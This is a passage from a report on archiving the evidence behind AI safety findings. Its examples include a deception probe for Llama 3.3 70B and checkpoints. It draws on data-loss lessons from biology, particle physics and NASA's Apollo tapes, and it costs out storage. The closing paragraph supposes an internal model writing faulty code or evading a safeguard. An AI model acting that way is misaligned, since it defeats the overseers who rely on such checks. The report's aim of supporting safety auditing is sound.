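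Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy because they mostly cancelled out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed one way and 6,813 the other, so accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005 at any position, and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate moved by at most 0.34 points.

In the dispute over the deception probe's detection rate, the original rate of 96% and the closest later one, 86.7%, differ by 9.3 points, more than 25 times the largest shift Khatri found. Rounding is therefore very unlikely to be the main explanation, but the comparison is rough. Khatri's models were much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and spotting spam is easier than spotting deception. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding because they have to work at low false-alarm rates on examples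 closer to the threshold. Public services may also use much larger batches than 16.

### What tolerance to record

An archive should record how closely a repeat has to match the original. The required match differs for each part of the evidence, and Khatri's results suggest the following starting points.

| What the checker compares | Reasonable requirement |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, prompt tokens and original response tokens | Exact match |
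| Activations on the stored text | Within the variation measured before deposit; for bfloat16, about 5% |
| Probe verdicts on the stored text | The same, except for listed examples close to the threshold |
| AUROC on the stored text | Within about 0.001, or the measured variation if larger |
| Newly generated responses | Similar rates over many responses, with no exact match required |

The 5% limit is an estimate. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, every prompt's activations at an early layer changed by less than 3.2%, and deeper layers were typically about 1.6 times as noisy. When two runs processed different tokens, the early-layer difference was usually around 100%, and very few cases fell in between. A 5% limit should therefore distinguish ordinary rounding from a wrong prompt. It may be too loose to catch a slightly altered copy of the model, which the hash is meant to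 detect.

Measuring the variation would be better than borrowing these figures. Before depositing a finding, the researchers could run a set of prompts at several batch sizes and, if possible, on two kinds of GPU, and record the largest change in the activations and in the probe's scores. Any example whose score is closer to the threshold than the largest score change could be classified differently in a faithful repeat, and a finding that depends on such examples was fragile from the start. The archive should therefore list them individually.

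The most useful precaution is to keep the original responses as tokens. A later checker can then run the model on the stored tokens and read its activations without generating a new response. This removes the main source of changed verdicts in Khatri's study. If the claim is about how often the model deceives people, the checker still has to generate new responses, but should compare rates instead of individual responses.

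### A worked standard from particle physics

Particle physicists have a similar problem with smaller models. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator, use trained models to pick out rare collisions, and other physicists later want to apply the same models to new theories. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) reviews several attempts to reuse models published by ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments.

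ATLAS published the model it used in one search for new particles, along with code that applied the model and the distribution of its scores. An outside team rebuilt the analysis and got results that agreed well with the originals. For another search, ATLAS published a neural network in a standard format, but one of the network's inputs was a score from a separate program that outsiders couldn't run. Five outside tools implemented this search, and all had trouble matching ATLAS's figures even before they applied the network. The network's scores then differed significantly too, and depended heavily on how people imitated the missing input. In a third case, ATLAS released weights and code but didn't describe the inputs and outputs or provide instructions.

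All of these files could have passed a fixity check. The difference was how much outsiders knew about what to put into the model and what should come out. The guide's recommendations mostly cover this, and they transfer well to a deception probe.

| Recommendation in the guide | Equivalent for a deception probe |
|---|---|
| Define every input, including its units and order | Store the token sequences, layer, token positions and normalisation constants |
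| Provide sample inputs with their expected outputs | Store some prompts and responses with their activations and probe scores |
| Report results before and after applying the model | Report scores before applying the threshold, then the verdicts |
| Publish validated code that runs | Include the scripts for scoring and setting the threshold |
| Use a stable format with few software dependencies | Save w and b as plain numbers, with the formula |
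| Export the files again and retest them periodically | Repeat the sample test after each change of format or software |

The sample inputs are especially valuable because they help locate a fault. If the tokens differ, the fault may be in the tokenizer or chat format. If the tokens match but the activations are far apart, the weights or the layer may be wrong. If the activations match but the scores don't, the problem is in the probe or its code. Araz and colleagues also say that validation material doesn't need polished presentation, since requiring it would in practice only keep the material from being published.

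### Running the model on later machines

Araz and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a model file saved in 2023 will still give identical results in 2050. They advise against Python's "pickle" format for long-term storage, because it works only with Python and can depend on particular versions of other software. For neural networks they prefer ONNX, a format that many programs can read. But ONNX's industrial backers care more about moving models between today's systems than about preservation, and it didn't support every kind of model when Araz and colleagues wrote.

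Language models are also too large for a single ONNX file, which can hold at most two gigabytes. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights take up at least 16 gigabytes. ONNX can keep the weights in separate files, but each file needs its own hash. A linear probe is much easier to preserve, since a future researcher could write its formula in almost any programming language.

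A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so updates elsewhere on the computer don't affect it. It still relies on the computer's own GPU and driver, and old libraries may not work with a new GPU. Containers can also be hard to obtain. Particle physicists use a system called RECAST to preserve some analyses in containers, but Araz and colleagues note that physicists outside the experiments generally can't use them.

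If the original GPU is no longer available, an emulator might reproduce its arithmetic on another machine. Cooper and colleagues describe one called Hawkeye, which runs on ordinary processors and imitates the matrix circuits of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Hawkeye's developers report that exact reproduction is roughly ten times slower. Someone also has to work out how each new generation of GPUs rounds numbers, preferably while there are still working ones to test.

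Researchers can avoid some of this by fixing the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab kept the order the same when batch size changed, and all 1,000 responses about Feynman became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The lab's method doesn't guarantee the same results on different GPUs, but Cooper and colleagues' method does for matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work. It gave identical results on all three GPUs in all seven tests. It relies on basic operations defined by a public standard, so future machines that follow the standard should be able to repeat them. Other parts of the model, such as the attention layers, could still vary. Researchers also have to use the method when they produce the original finding, because it can't recreate an order of addition that nobody recorded.

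When exact repetition is impossible, stored activations still let a checker repeat the later steps. Khatri reran all the probe experiments on the saved activations and got exactly the same accuracy every time. Khatri had neglected to record which tokens the models produced, but had saved their scores for every possible next token and could recover the tokens by finding the highest score. This worked only at the four saved positions, so Khatri couldn't tell whether two responses had differed between them.

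Schwarz also released activations and scores, which are enough to refit some of the probes and recalculate the main results. But Schwarz withheld many of the prompts because they contain harmful instructions, so outsiders can't use the package to produce the activations again. Schwarz warns that someone might still partly reconstruct the withheld prompts from the activations.

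## What other sciences learned from keeping and losing data

Researchers have studied the internals of large language models for only a few years, so nobody knows how much of the evidence will survive for twenty. Biologists, physicists and NASA have kept data for much longer, and some of them have measured or investigated what they lost. AI companies differ from them in guarding trade secrets and in holding some files that could be dangerous if stolen.

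### How quickly research data disappear

In April 2013, Vines, Albert and colleagues requested the data behind 516 biology papers for their study *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (2013). To make the papers comparable, they chose only those that applied the same statistical method to body measurements of plants or animals. The papers were published in odd-numbered years from 1991 to 2011, and none of their data was already public. The team searched for authors' email addresses in the papers and online, and sent a reminder after three weeks.

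The team received 101 datasets and learned that another 20 existed but that the authors wouldn't share them, so they could confirm that 23% of the datasets survived. For 37 papers, the authors said the data were lost or out of reach, for example on a stolen computer, in a parent's attic, or on a floppy disk they no longer had a drive to read. For the other 358 papers, the team found no working address, got no reply, or got a reply that didn't establish whether the data survived.

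Among the papers whose authors said whether their data still existed, the odds that it did fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a dataset with a 90% chance of surviving has odds of 9 to 1. Ten more years at this rate would reduce the odds to about 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance.

The paper's yearly counts suggest that the decline was less steady than a single rate implies.

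| Year of publication | Papers with a clear answer | Data still existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | 29 | 11 (38%) |
| 1997–2005 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 2007–2011 | 74 | 65 (88%) |

Most of the drop is between the oldest papers and the rest. The storage media of the early 1990s may explain this as much as age does, and the team couldn't separate the two effects because it contacted everyone in the same year. The odds of finding a working email address for an author also fell by 7% for each year of a paper's age, although about half of the authors with a working address replied, however old the paper was.

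Software may be harder to get than data from the start. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024) examined a branch of software engineering and estimated that authors made about 29% of datasets and 23% of programs available on publication. The overall share rose by only about five percentage points between the oldest papers (1998) and the newest (2019).

The 17% rate shouldn't be applied directly to AI. A company that stores its weights in a professional data centre is in a very different position from a biologist who keeps data on floppy disks. But many probes and activation dumps come from small academic teams whose members soon move on, and their situation is much like the biologist's. Large files add to the risk of loss, since few people keep a spare copy of several terabytes at home.

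### Promises to share data on request

Many journals require authors to state whether others can have their data, and a common answer is that the data are available on reasonable request. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested such promises in papers that 333 journals published in January 2019. They asked for the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 254 authors replied, and 122 (6.8%) provided the data.

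Vines and colleagues got data for 19% of the papers they studied, most of which were much older. The two studies aren't quite comparable, because the later one covered health research, where privacy can be a good reason to refuse. But Gabelica and colleagues concluded that authors who promise to share comply no more often than authors who promise nothing. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, an earlier and much smaller test, had a similar result. Six of the 38 authors who had indicated that their data were available sent them.

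Journals rarely enforce these promises. Metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?* describes researchers who waited almost six months for data that a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* had promised, then complained to the journal. The journal replied that it encourages sharing but "does not mandate such sharing". Stricter policies may still let authors decide how to share their data. *PLOS ONE* requires sharing and prefers authors to use a public repository, but Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, examined 47,593 papers and found that authors reported doing so in only about 20% of data availability statements.

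Web links are also a weak substitute for a deposit. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of "reference rot", which covers both links that no longer work and pages whose contents have changed. Klein and colleagues put it at about one in five in 2014. In a 2017 study of doctoral theses, Massicotte and Botter found that 23% of the links were dead and that the content had changed in roughly half of cases. Changed content is harder to notice than a dead link, just as a redirect to a newer model is harder to notice than an error message.

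All this is a reason to be sceptical when an AI company offers to provide material by email, as Goodfire does for the features it removed from its SAEs. A company has stronger commercial reasons to refuse than a biologist, and the employee who knew where the files were may have left. But there are few leading AI companies, so one person could keep track of all their promises, which nobody could do for every author in 333 journals.

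### How biologists made deposit routine

The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Deposit was voluntary at first, and by the 1980s many biologists feared that valuable structures would be lost. Several committees spent years discussing what scientists should have to deposit, and the biochemist Fred Richards collected almost 200 colleagues' signatures on a petition to make deposit mandatory.

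In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines that asked authors to deposit the coordinates, which give the position of each atom. Depositing the structure factors, the processed X-ray measurements behind those positions, was optional, and authors could ask the archive to hold an entry back for a time. Some people had wanted the guidelines to ask for more. Journals then began to require deposit for publication, and nearly all the relevant ones now do.

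The concessions mattered less as depositing data became normal. In January 1999 the Protein Data Bank reported that authors were asking it to hold back only about 20% of new entries, down from more than 75% a year earlier, and that it was receiving structure factors for most X-ray structures. In its *Instructions to Journals*, wwPDB, which manages the archive, now advises journals to require both the coordinates and the experimental data, and to have them released when the paper appears.

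Requiring researchers to deposit their measurements as well as their results has exposed at least one serious fraud. In 2006, *Nature* published a structure of C3b, a protein of the immune system. Other crystallographers examined the deposited structure factors and pointed out in 2007 that the data lacked the signal that liquid in a real crystal produces. The University of Alabama at Birmingham later concluded that this structure and about ten others from the same researcher were false or fabricated. With only the atomic coordinates, critics could have said that the structure looked odd, but they would have had much less evidence that the experiment was not genuine.

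GenBank, the US government's archive of DNA sequences, gives each deposited sequence an accession number. Journals ask for that number before they publish, so an editor can check that authors have deposited their data. GenBank also exchanges data with partner archives in Europe and Japan, so the collection doesn't depend on one institution. Public funders pay most of the costs of both GenBank and the Protein Data Bank, and neither charges people to deposit or download data.

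Archived data can still be wrong. In 2020, Steinegger and Salzberg found more than two million GenBank entries that contained DNA from the wrong organism. They could look for such errors because the sequences were all in one public collection, where a computer could compare them.

AI researchers could copy much of this for work on open models. A linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B consists of several thousand numbers, and its prompts, labels and code are small too. A conference could require authors to deposit these files and provide an accession number before it accepts a paper. The deposit would include a hash of the model weights, which are much larger and could stay where they are.

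The rule would do little about closed models. Biologists comply because they need to publish in journals, but an AI company can publish a system card on its own website. Even in biology, the rule doesn't affect the many protein structures that drug companies have never published. Governments use other means to obtain evidence from such companies, including record-keeping rules for drug studies. The option to hold an entry back is more useful here, because a company could deposit an SAE in an archive on the day it published a finding, and the archive could keep it sealed until the model was obsolete. That would address many concerns about trade secrets, but not the risk from files that would still be dangerous years later.

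### Data that need their own software

Particle physicists face a problem closer to that of AI researchers, because physicists' data are useless without complicated software. A detector records electrical signals, and programs have to reconstruct the particles that caused them. Physicists also simulate collisions to find out what the detector would have missed. If any of these programs stops working, nobody can properly analyse the recorded collisions, even if the data survive.

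An international collaboration called DPHEP (Data Preservation in High Energy Physics) has worked on preserving particle physics data since 2009. One of its reports, *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023), defines data as everything created in planning, running and using an experiment, including software, manuals, logbooks and minutes of meetings. DPHEP distinguishes four levels of preservation, each of which includes the levels below it. The last column of this table gives a rough equivalent of each level for a deception probe.

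| Level | What physicists keep | What it allows | Equivalent for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra information about a published result | Understanding the result better | Exact scores and threshold |
| 2 | Data in a simplified format | Teaching and simple exercises | A table of each response and its score |
| 3 | Analysis software and the data it reads | New analyses that rely on the existing reconstruction | Activations, labels, probe and scoring code |
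| 4 | Raw data, with the software for reconstruction and simulation | Everything the original team could do | Weights, tokenizer, prompts and all the software |

Bethke (2010), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, points out that the first two levels don't allow new or improved analyses and that the third allows only some. For AI, level 3 corresponds to recomputing from stored activations and level 4 to rerunning the model.

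### Recovering the JADE experiment

JADE, a detector at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, recorded collisions between electrons and positrons from 1979 to 1986. Bethke, who had worked on it, later helped bring its data back into use. In *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e- collider*, Bethke and Wagner (2022) describe how the experiment nearly lost everything.

The data filled thousands of tapes, and the collaboration had no plan for them after the last papers came out. DESY's computer centre moved unused tapes to an archive, then deleted them if they stayed unused and the person responsible didn't answer its warnings. Most of the simulated data was lost this way. In the early 1990s the centre packed the remaining tapes into 23 aluminium boxes and removed them from its general catalogue. By 1995 it also needed the space the boxes took up, and a year later it decided to phase out the mainframe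 that could read the tapes.

A few former members then began copying the data to newer cartridges. They had to deal with several problems:

- **The file format.** JADE had used an early version of a data format called BOS. The program library for reading it had vanished from DESY, although users could mark important software as "holy" to protect it from deletion. After a long search somebody found the source code, but it no longer compiled.
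- **The order of bytes.** To save memory, JADE's programmers had packed several pieces of information into single numbers. Computers that store the bytes of a number in a different order would misread them.
- **Missing files.** The luminosity files record how many collisions the accelerator could have produced in each run, and physicists need them to turn a count of events into a rate. A worldwide search among former members failed. Eventually Jan Olsson found a printout at DESY, on green recycled paper and too faint to scan, so the team typed the numbers in by hand. A checksum program that had survived with the old software found five typing errors.

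The program that simulated the muon detector is lost, and the team left the raw data out of the copy it finished in 1997. Still, the recovered software worked by 1999, and by 2013 it had led to three doctoral theses and ten journal papers.

The best-known results concern the strength of the force that binds quarks together. When JADE was running, physicists knew this strength to within about 14%. Bethke reports a reanalysis of the JADE data with an uncertainty of about 4%. The comparison is rough because the two figures refer to different energies. Most of the gain came from theory and methods that didn't exist in 1986. Newer models also fit JADE's lowest-energy data, which physicists had hardly used at the time because their models didn't fit it. The new results were always compatible with what JADE had published, so the reanalysis also served as a check on the original work.

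JADE's members decided in 2022 to release everything publicly. They completed the release in 2026, according to a later DPHEP report, *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bellis, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). CERN's *About JADE* lists reconstructed data, an example analysis, and a virtual machine, a file that imitates a computer with the right software already installed.

A virtual machine can fail too. Basaglia and colleagues mention one for CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Its old software stopped working when the data servers adopted stricter security settings that it couldn't meet. The alternative is to keep adapting the software to new computers and testing that it still gives the right results. This takes continuous work, and the scientists who could judge the results gradually leave.

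### How well physicists preserve data now

Despite JADE's example, *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Arbey, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the heritage of complex experiments is "in general lost" and estimates that only a few percent of experiments take an active part in preservation.

When physicists preserve their data, they seem to get good value for money. Basaglia and colleagues estimate that dedicated preservation projects cost at most a few thousandths of an experiment's total budget and lead to about 10% of its publications. BABAR, a detector in California that stopped recording in 2008, published 471 papers before 2012 and another 154 afterwards. These estimates come from people who run such projects, and they probably understate the cost because much of the work is voluntary. Some of the later papers might also have appeared without a dedicated project. But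 even at several times the estimated cost, preservation would be much cheaper than building a new accelerator.

New methods keep making old data more valuable. Bellis and colleagues describe a team that applied a modern neural network to data recorded in 1994 by ALEPH, a detector at CERN. The network looked for sprays of particles that come from one type of quark. It found the same share of them as older methods did, with up to ten times fewer false positives. This is the best evidence from another field for keeping activations and weights after a probe has found nothing.

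According to the same report, physicists who checked the files of DELPHI, another CERN detector, found that some were corrupt. One had held the raw data of the first collision recorded at such a collider to produce a pair of W bosons. They could restore that event only because another file contained a copy. CERN has several copies of the data from DELPHI and its sister experiments, but all are in the same building. A Czech group is now building a second archive for DELPHI elsewhere.

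BABAR has copies of its data in several countries, but almost all the computers its members use for analysis are 10 to 20 years old, and some have already failed. The collaboration has preserved its data, software and documentation, yet it knows of no openly accessible system where outsiders could process the full dataset. An AI company could end up in the same position if it kept a model's weights but nothing that could still run them.

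File size is a weaker reason for AI companies not to archive their models than it might seem. The Czech group copied 32 terabytes of DELPHI data, about the size of 230 copies of Llama 3.3 70B's weights. CERN's public portal holds more than five petabytes (Saiz, 2026), enough for over 35,000 copies. Saving every intermediate checkpoint and the activations for every test would take far more space than the final weights, but AI companies could choose what to keep, as physicists do.

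Physicists also keep some data without publishing them. ATLAS (2026) says it will preserve its raw data but not release them on a large scale, because the dataset is too large and too hard to document. BABAR lets outsiders apply for associate membership, and received five requests in the first half of 2026. A similar arrangement could let safety researchers work on a retired model inside the company that owns it. CERN's policy requires experiments to release substantial datasets within five years of collecting them, which gives the original team time to publish first. A fixed delay might also protect an AI company's trade secrets, but it wouldn't make dangerous weights safe to release.

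JADE's software and data survived because individuals kept copies of the software in private accounts and one member stored a spare set of the data in an office. An AI company can't rely on this for a closed model, because it would be a serious security breach if employees kept private copies of a powerful model's weights. The better a company protects its models, the less likely anyone is to find a forgotten copy, so the company has to decide to keep them while it still has them. *Recommendations for Best Practices for Data Preservation and Open Science in HEP* (2025) gives physicists similar advice for different reasons. It recommends that experiments start preservation work while they are still collecting data and agree early on who will take over custody.

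### The Apollo 11 tapes

NASA probably erased its best recordings of the first moonwalk to reuse the tape. *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*, NASA's report on its own investigation, found no bad intent and no broken rule.

The camera on the Moon sent pictures at 10 frames per second, a format ordinary television couldn't show. Equipment on the ground converted them for broadcast, which made them much blurrier. Three tracking stations also recorded the original signal on about 45 reels of tape, in case the live broadcast failed. The broadcast worked, and after a few months NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center decided that the Apollo programme no longer needed the tapes and sent them to a government records centre.

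Decades later, retired engineers saw photographs of the original pictures and realised that digital technology could now make good video from the tapes. They began searching, but the paperwork listed many shipments only as "magnetic tapes", with no mission or contents given. One former employee had kept detailed logbooks, but nobody could find them. The manager who had received the tapes had died in 1997.

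The searchers eventually identified a shipment of 2,614 containers of Apollo tapes. Goddard had withdrawn all but two of them, mostly in the 1970s, and the withdrawal cards often didn't name the person who took them. In the early 1980s NASA was short of tape, partly because a new manufacturing process had produced tape that fell apart and partly because its Landsat satellites needed more. Between 1981 and 1983, Goddard withdrew another 42,996 boxes. A former division chief remembered telling staff to strip the labels from old tapes and erase the tapes for reuse.

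The evidence is circumstantial, since no surviving record shows that anyone erased these 45 reels. But NASA found no trace of them elsewhere and concluded that Goddard had either reused the tapes or thrown them away to save storage costs. It also concluded that staff had followed all the procedures and that nobody had ever recognised what was on the tapes.

AI companies could easily make the same mistake. They always need storage, and an intermediate checkpoint looks like a spare copy once training is finished. The staff who manage the storage may not know that an interpretability team used it for a safety finding. Deleting it also takes much less effort than recalling thousands of boxes. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint of this kind in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

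Secrecy makes this risk greater, because outsiders can't look for a checkpoint they have never heard of. Enthusiasts outside NASA began the search for the tapes, and NASA set up a formal team only after newspapers around the world had reported the loss. A company could reduce the risk by labeling every file behind a published finding with the finding's name and requiring a named person's approval to delete it. NASA had part of such a rule. According to the former division chief, staff needed permission from the Johnson Space Center to erase Apollo data, but nobody could remember who would have given it.

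The searchers did find good copies of the lower-quality broadcast at CBS News and in Australia, and NASA paid a film-restoration company to improve them. If an AI company lost a model's internals, researchers might still have transcripts of its responses, but they could not recover the activations from those transcripts.

### Archival standards and certification

The usual framework for a long-term archive is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), which the world's space agencies developed together and which is now an international standard. It describes what an archive must do without prescribing particular software. The archive must obtain enough control over the material to preserve it, and it must decide who the future users will be and what they can be expected to know. It must also keep enough information with each file for those users to understand it without asking the people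 who made it.

An archive that follows OAIS stores each object with a description of its format, origin and relation to other objects, along with fixity information, which shows whether the object has been altered. An evidence package applies much the same idea to a safety finding, and Araz and colleagues' advice to physicists about reusable models has the same aim.

Certification is meant to show that an archive does what it should. To earn the CoreTrustSeal, a common certificate for research archives, an archive assesses itself against published requirements, and reviewers from other archives check its answers. The requirements cover funding, staff, security, procedures, and plans for the holdings if the archive closes. A stricter standard, ISO 16363, requires a full audit by outsiders.

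There is little direct evidence that certification prevents loss. Nobody seems to have compared how much data certified and uncertified archives lose, and a comparison would be difficult because well-funded archives are more likely to apply. The Protein Data Bank had preserved structures for about thirty years before OAIS existed, so an archive can succeed without it.

Some of the practices behind the standards have better evidence. Basaglia and colleagues report that CERN copies its data to new tapes about every 18 months and checks at the same time that all the files are still there. The corrupt DELPHI files show that damage can still go unnoticed, and that a copy stored elsewhere can be used to repair it. JADE's luminosity files show why an archive should check that it has everything needed for an analysis while the people who would know are still working.

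An AI company could follow OAIS without making anything public, since the standard lets an archive restrict access. It would be harder to show that users could work with the archive without the company's help. A good test would be whether outside researchers could repeat one published finding using a stored model and its documentation. They could work on the company's own secure computers so that the weights never have to leave the building.

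AI archives still have little experience of their own to draw on. Tonkin and Tourte, in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, find few established practices for preserving AI models and their data. They also note that an archive may have to change a dataset it was meant to keep unchanged, a problem JADE never had. Training data often contain personal information, and European law lets people withdraw their consent or ask for their data to be erased.

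## What to keep, what it costs and who should hold it

An AI company could save all the data behind a safety finding, or only the files that nobody could recreate. Saving everything costs far more, because a model's activations can take up thousands of times as much space as the model itself.

### The size of weights and activations

Two formulas give the sizes:

- Weights: parameters × bytes per parameter
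- Activations: tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 activations per token (the layer's width). Researchers usually store the model's numbers at two bytes each, so the weights take 70 billion × 2 bytes, or about 140 GB. One layer's activations take 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 16 KB, per token. That comes to about 33 GB for two million tokens and 16 TB for a billion. Activations from all 80 layers take more space than the weights after about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. For a billion tokens, they would take about 1.3 petabytes (1,300 TB), as much as about 9,000 copies of the weights.

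The tools are much smaller. A linear probe for Llama has 8,193 numbers and takes about 33 KB at four bytes per number. The encoder and decoder vectors of an SAE with 131,000 features would take 4.3 GB at two bytes per number (2 × 131,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes).

Researchers can also save less for each token. To find the error in the deception probe's threshold, a checker needed only the probe's score for each token and a record of where each response began and ended. For two million tokens, those scores would take about 8 MB, but they couldn't be used to test a different probe. Researchers could also save only the active SAE features. With 121 active at a time, their index numbers and strengths take about 700 bytes per token instead of 16 KB, but this loses whatever the SAE failed to capture.

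### Storage prices

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.00099 per GB per month for its cheapest archival storage, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. That is about $12 per TB per year. Google's archival rate is about a fifth higher, at roughly $0.0012 per gibibyte (slightly more than a GB) per month, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. At the AWS rate, one copy of each item would cost:

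| Item for Llama 3.3 70B | Size | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 131,000 features | 4.3 GB | $0.05 |
| One layer, 2 million tokens | 33 GB | $0.39 |
| Weights | 140 GB | $1.66 |
| All layers, 2 million tokens | 2.6 TB | $31 |
| One layer, 1 billion tokens | 16 TB | $195 |
| All layers, 1 billion tokens | 1.3 PB | $15,600 |

These prices are for files that people rarely open. Restoring a file takes 12 to 48 hours, and the customer pays for the restore and for a temporary copy in ordinary storage. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, a customer who deletes a file within 180 days still pays for all 180 days, so the service is a poor choice for checkpoints that a company plans to keep for a month.

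Downloading archived data can cost more than storing it. In one of AWS's examples, sending data from Ireland to the internet costs $0.09 per GB. At that rate, downloading a file once costs as much as storing it for seven and a half years, and downloading the 16 TB from one layer would cost about $1,475. AWS doesn't charge for moving data to its own computers in the same region, so checkers could avoid most of this cost by running their analysis there.

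AWS keeps copies at several sites, all within one region, and designs the service to lose about one file in 100 billion each year. That figure covers equipment failure but not a customer who deletes the wrong file or stops paying. A lock that prevents deletion for a fixed period would help with mistaken deletions, and a similar safeguard could have helped NASA keep the Apollo tapes. A second copy in another region doubles the yearly bill and adds a transfer charge of about $0.02 per GB, or $2.80 for Llama's weights. A copy with a different company would also protect against a dispute with AWS.

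Custodians shouldn't assume that storage will keep getting cheaper. Amazon (2019) launched this service at the same $0.00099, so the list price hasn't fallen in more than seven years. Custodians that buy their own equipment face rising prices. Shanklin (2026) reported in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that hard drives and solid-state drives had doubled in price because AI data centres need so much storage. Two months later, Kovar (2026) reported in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that the storage company NetApp had raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40%. Still, if Amazon doubled its price too, storing one copy of Llama's weights would cost $3.33 a year.

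### Staff, security and computing

Most of the cost of an archive will probably be staff. CERN's plan for a central model registry included about a third of one person's time. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, a third of their time costs about $67,000, more than four times the yearly storage bill for the 1.3 petabytes. But one person can look after many models, so the cost per model falls as the archive grows.

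Published figures for the cost of guarding a frontier model's weights are hard to find. A developer already protects its current models and can keep old ones in the same system, perhaps at little extra cost. A new custodian would have to build that protection from scratch, and in the EU the Code of Practice's security rule also covers stored weights. If outsiders are to run experiments, the custodian also needs a secure platform for them to work on. Tonkin and Tourte note that such platforms, which medical researchers use for sensitive data, tend to be difficult and expensive to provide.

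Running an old model costs far more than storing it. In October 2026, customers paid about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Llama's weights need at least two H100s, and four leave room to process long texts. Renting four all year at the lower price would cost about $96,000, more than 50,000 times the price of storing the weights. This helps explain the judgement in Mowshowitz's article that keeping every old model available in the usual way isn't practical at present. If the custodian ran Llama for only one week each quarter, the bill would fall to about $7,400 a year, and researchers could plan their experiments for those weeks.

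### When to store activations and when to recompute them

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so processing a billion tokens with Llama takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of its rated maximum, the job takes about 97 GPU-hours and costs about $270. One run produces the activations of all 80 layers.

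Storing one layer's activations for the same billion tokens costs $195 a year. Suppose someone stores ℓ layers for y years and researchers use them k times. Storage is then cheaper than recomputing if

195 × ℓ × y < 270 × k.

The costs of storing activations and recomputing them both rise in proportion to the number of tokens, so the size of the dataset doesn't affect which is cheaper. Storing one layer for ten years pays off if researchers use it at least eight times, while storing all 80 layers takes almost 600 uses to pay off. It is therefore usually cheaper to keep the weights and the text and recompute the activations when somebody needs them.

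Price is a poor guide in two situations. The first is when the set of activations is small, because the amounts are trivial compared with the cost of the staff time needed to get an old model running again. One layer for two million tokens costs $3.90 to store for ten years, while an engineer might spend days on the old software. The second is when a checker can't recompute the activations at all because the developer won't share the weights or has deleted them.

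*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a collection of English and Czech writing by AI models, made for linguists. Its creators generally don't collect text from open models, because they can archive the weights and generate the text later, when energy may be cheaper. They collect text from closed models immediately, because companies change or withdraw those models. They missed the original GPT-3, which they think is "probably lost forever".

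Archivists use the term "significant properties" for the qualities an object must keep to remain useful. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) argues that these urgently need to be defined for AI, and that preservation must cover models, training data, infrastructure and software libraries. The task is easier for a safety finding, because the claim determines what a checker needs. A reasonable rule is to keep the weights, the exact input and output tokens, the labels, the code and the original probe or SAE in every case, and to decide about activations as follows.

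| Situation | Activations to store |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Those behind the published scores, at the layers the tool reads |
| Only the developer has the weights | The same, plus other layers that a critic might want to test |
| The developer is about to delete the weights | Every layer, for all the safety tests |
| A large exploratory run with no published finding | None beyond a small sample for testing the software |

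The first row includes some activations even though anyone could recompute them, because a rerun on different hardware can change the result on borderline examples. Activations can partly reveal the text that produced them, so a custodian has to protect them whenever that text is dangerous or private.

### A probe, a training run and an internal model

If the deception probe's training examples, test responses and Alpaca controls come to two million tokens, their activations after layer 22 would take 33 GB. Those activations are enough to recheck the scores and threshold, and to fit other probes at the same layer. Saving all 80 layers would cost $31 a year and would help critics, who have since disagreed about which layer to use. There is less need for this with Llama, because the model is public and a critic can recompute any other layer in minutes once it is running. If Llama were closed,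 the $31 would be worth paying, since outsiders would have no other way to test a different layer.

Intermediate checkpoints are more expensive to store. EleutherAI kept 154 for each Pythia model, and the same number for a model of Llama's size would take up about 22 TB and cost $260 a year. A checkpoint is several times larger if it can be used to resume training, because it also includes the optimiser state, a set of running averages for every parameter. Researchers don't need the optimiser state to read activations, so a developer could delete it and keep the weights.

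A large developer can easily afford even $260, but it may train many models, some much larger than Llama. If it can't keep every checkpoint, it should start with those used in safety findings, such as the one in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It should then keep the checkpoints from the beginning and end of each training stage, so that researchers can compare the model before and after. It could add others at intervals, closer together early in training, where researchers found Pythia's checkpoints too far apart.

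When only a company's employees use a model, outsiders have no transcripts of it. If the model wrote faulty code or evaded a safeguard, investigators would have only what the company had kept. The decision to preserve such a model should depend on what it could do inside the company, such as change code or run experiments, not on whether the company released it.

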